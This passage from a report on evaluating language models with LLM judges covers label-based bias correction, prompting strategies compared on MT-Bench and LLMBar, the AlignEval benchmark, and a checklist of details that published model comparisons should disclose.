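A candidate's score in a preference benchmark is its win rate, so the proof doesn't cover a judge that is right 80% of the time on an evenly matched pair. The saving in labels is still usually small. If the judge's errors fall equally on both sides, 85% agreement makes each human label worth 1.96 labels without the judge. At 67% agreement, about the best any evaluator achieved on individual Arena votes in Frick and colleagues' test, each is worth 1.13. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench, the limit on this gain stayed below two for all six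 candidates. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The limit is higher where judging is much easier than answering. In a version of the proof that lets the judge express uncertainty, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the candidate could make each label worth up to four labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the labels differently, building the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance into the estimate, and can allow for differences between kinds of answers. Contextual calibration, which worked best in the test for preference leakage, is another way to use the labels.

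The correction is only as good as the labels, which have to come from a random sample of the comparisons. Because a judge's bias differs between models, each candidate needs its own set of labels. At 200 labels each, 20 candidates would need 4,000.

### Better instructions for the same judge

Changing the judge's instructions requires far fewer resources. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared nine strategies across five judges. In the best strategy on MT-Bench, the judge used a rubric, reasoned step by step, and compared each pair in both orders, and the result was a tie if the two verdicts differed. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the correct label on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal.

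| Judge | MT-Bench, simple prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, simple prompt | LLMBar, combined | LLMBar, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 53.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 | 83.5 |

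The combined strategy helped three judges on MT-Bench and made no clear difference to the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash with this strategy had the highest agreement of any configuration, at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.

The combined strategy lowered three judges' scores on LLMBar. Judging in both orders is probably the main reason, since it lowered all five judges' scores when Soumik used it alone. One answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better, so every tie counts as a mistake. The same ties would affect a ranking less, because each would count as half a win. The lower LLMBar scores are therefore a good reason to avoid the combined strategy when checking individual answers, but a weak reason to avoid it when ranking models. Reasoning alone is safer for an unfamiliar judge, because it did not lower any judge's score on either test.

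None of the strategies reliably reduced the preference for padded answers. Reasoning only partly reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where zero means no preference.

### Ranking models by how well they judge

Liu and colleagues avoid having a judge rate the candidates' answers at all. Their benchmark, AlignEval, makes each candidate the judge, on the theory that a model that recognises good answers will also write them. They built it in three steps:

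1. GPT-4o compared 15 models' answers to Arena-Hard's prompts with a baseline's, in both orders.
2. They discarded the pairs on which GPT-4o contradicted itself, about half of the total, and kept one order of each remaining pair. This left 2,671 pairs.
3. Each candidate picks the better answer in every pair, and its score is its kappa with GPT-4o's verdicts. A second version uses verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

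The results for the 15 models fit the theory well. Based on GPT-4o's judgments, the models' ranking as judges and the ranking of their own Arena-Hard answers had a Spearman's rho of 0.97. Without the second step, rho was 0.79. On AlpacaEval's prompts, where more depends on taste, rho was 0.84.

AlignEval's ranking of 23 models had a correlation (rho) of 0.856 with Arena's style-controlled ranking when it used GPT-4o's verdicts, and 0.885 when it used Claude's. Averaging either AlignEval ranking with the ranking from IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, raised rho to 0.946, the same as averaging Arena-Hard with IFEval. AlignEval is cheaper than Arena-Hard because testing a new model requires no new verdicts from GPT-4o or Claude. But IFEval alone reached 0.919, so adding AlignEval raised the correlation only slightly.

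A model can't raise its AlignEval score by writing longer answers or adding headings, because the benchmark doesn't evaluate its answers. But it can still gain by sharing the preferences of the model that supplied the verdicts. The version using GPT-4o's verdicts ranked an earlier GPT-4o second, and the version using Claude's verdicts ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. A model trained on GPT-4o's answers might have a similar advantage, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. They do warn that a developer could raise a model's score by training it as a judge, without improving the answers it writes.

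### What a published comparison should disclose

No correction removes every bias, so readers of a comparison of open models need at least the following details to work out which biases may remain:

| Disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The teacher of each candidate, and any judge or reward model that selected its training data | A judge may favour its own students. If a developer keeps the teacher secret, the comparison should point that out. |
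| The judge's exact version and settings, including whether it reasoned first | Even two consecutive versions of Claude Sonnet ranked models differently. |
| The full prompt, and the rules for ties, refusals and answer order | A change of instructions can alter more than a third of the outcomes. |
| The baseline model, and each candidate's win rate against it | Win rates close to 0% or 100% say little about the order of the candidates. |
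| The number of reruns, and the score from each | A one-point difference may come from the judge's own inconsistency. |
| Confidence intervals that allow for the choice of prompts | This is usually the largest source of uncertainty about neighbouring ranks. |
| The number of human verdicts used to check the judge, and its agreement with them | Agreement between judges can't reveal a bias that they share. |

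Anyone who uses a panel should also report how many independent votes it is worth. Kohli recommends caution if that number is less than half the number of judges.

Han and Kim come close to this standard for judges, although they were not comparing students of known teachers. They published the judges' exact identifiers and settings, the prompt, the intervals, the results of repeated runs, and each change to their registered plan. They also released every verdict, so another researcher can drop a judge or count ties differently and recompute the ranking without paying for new verdicts.
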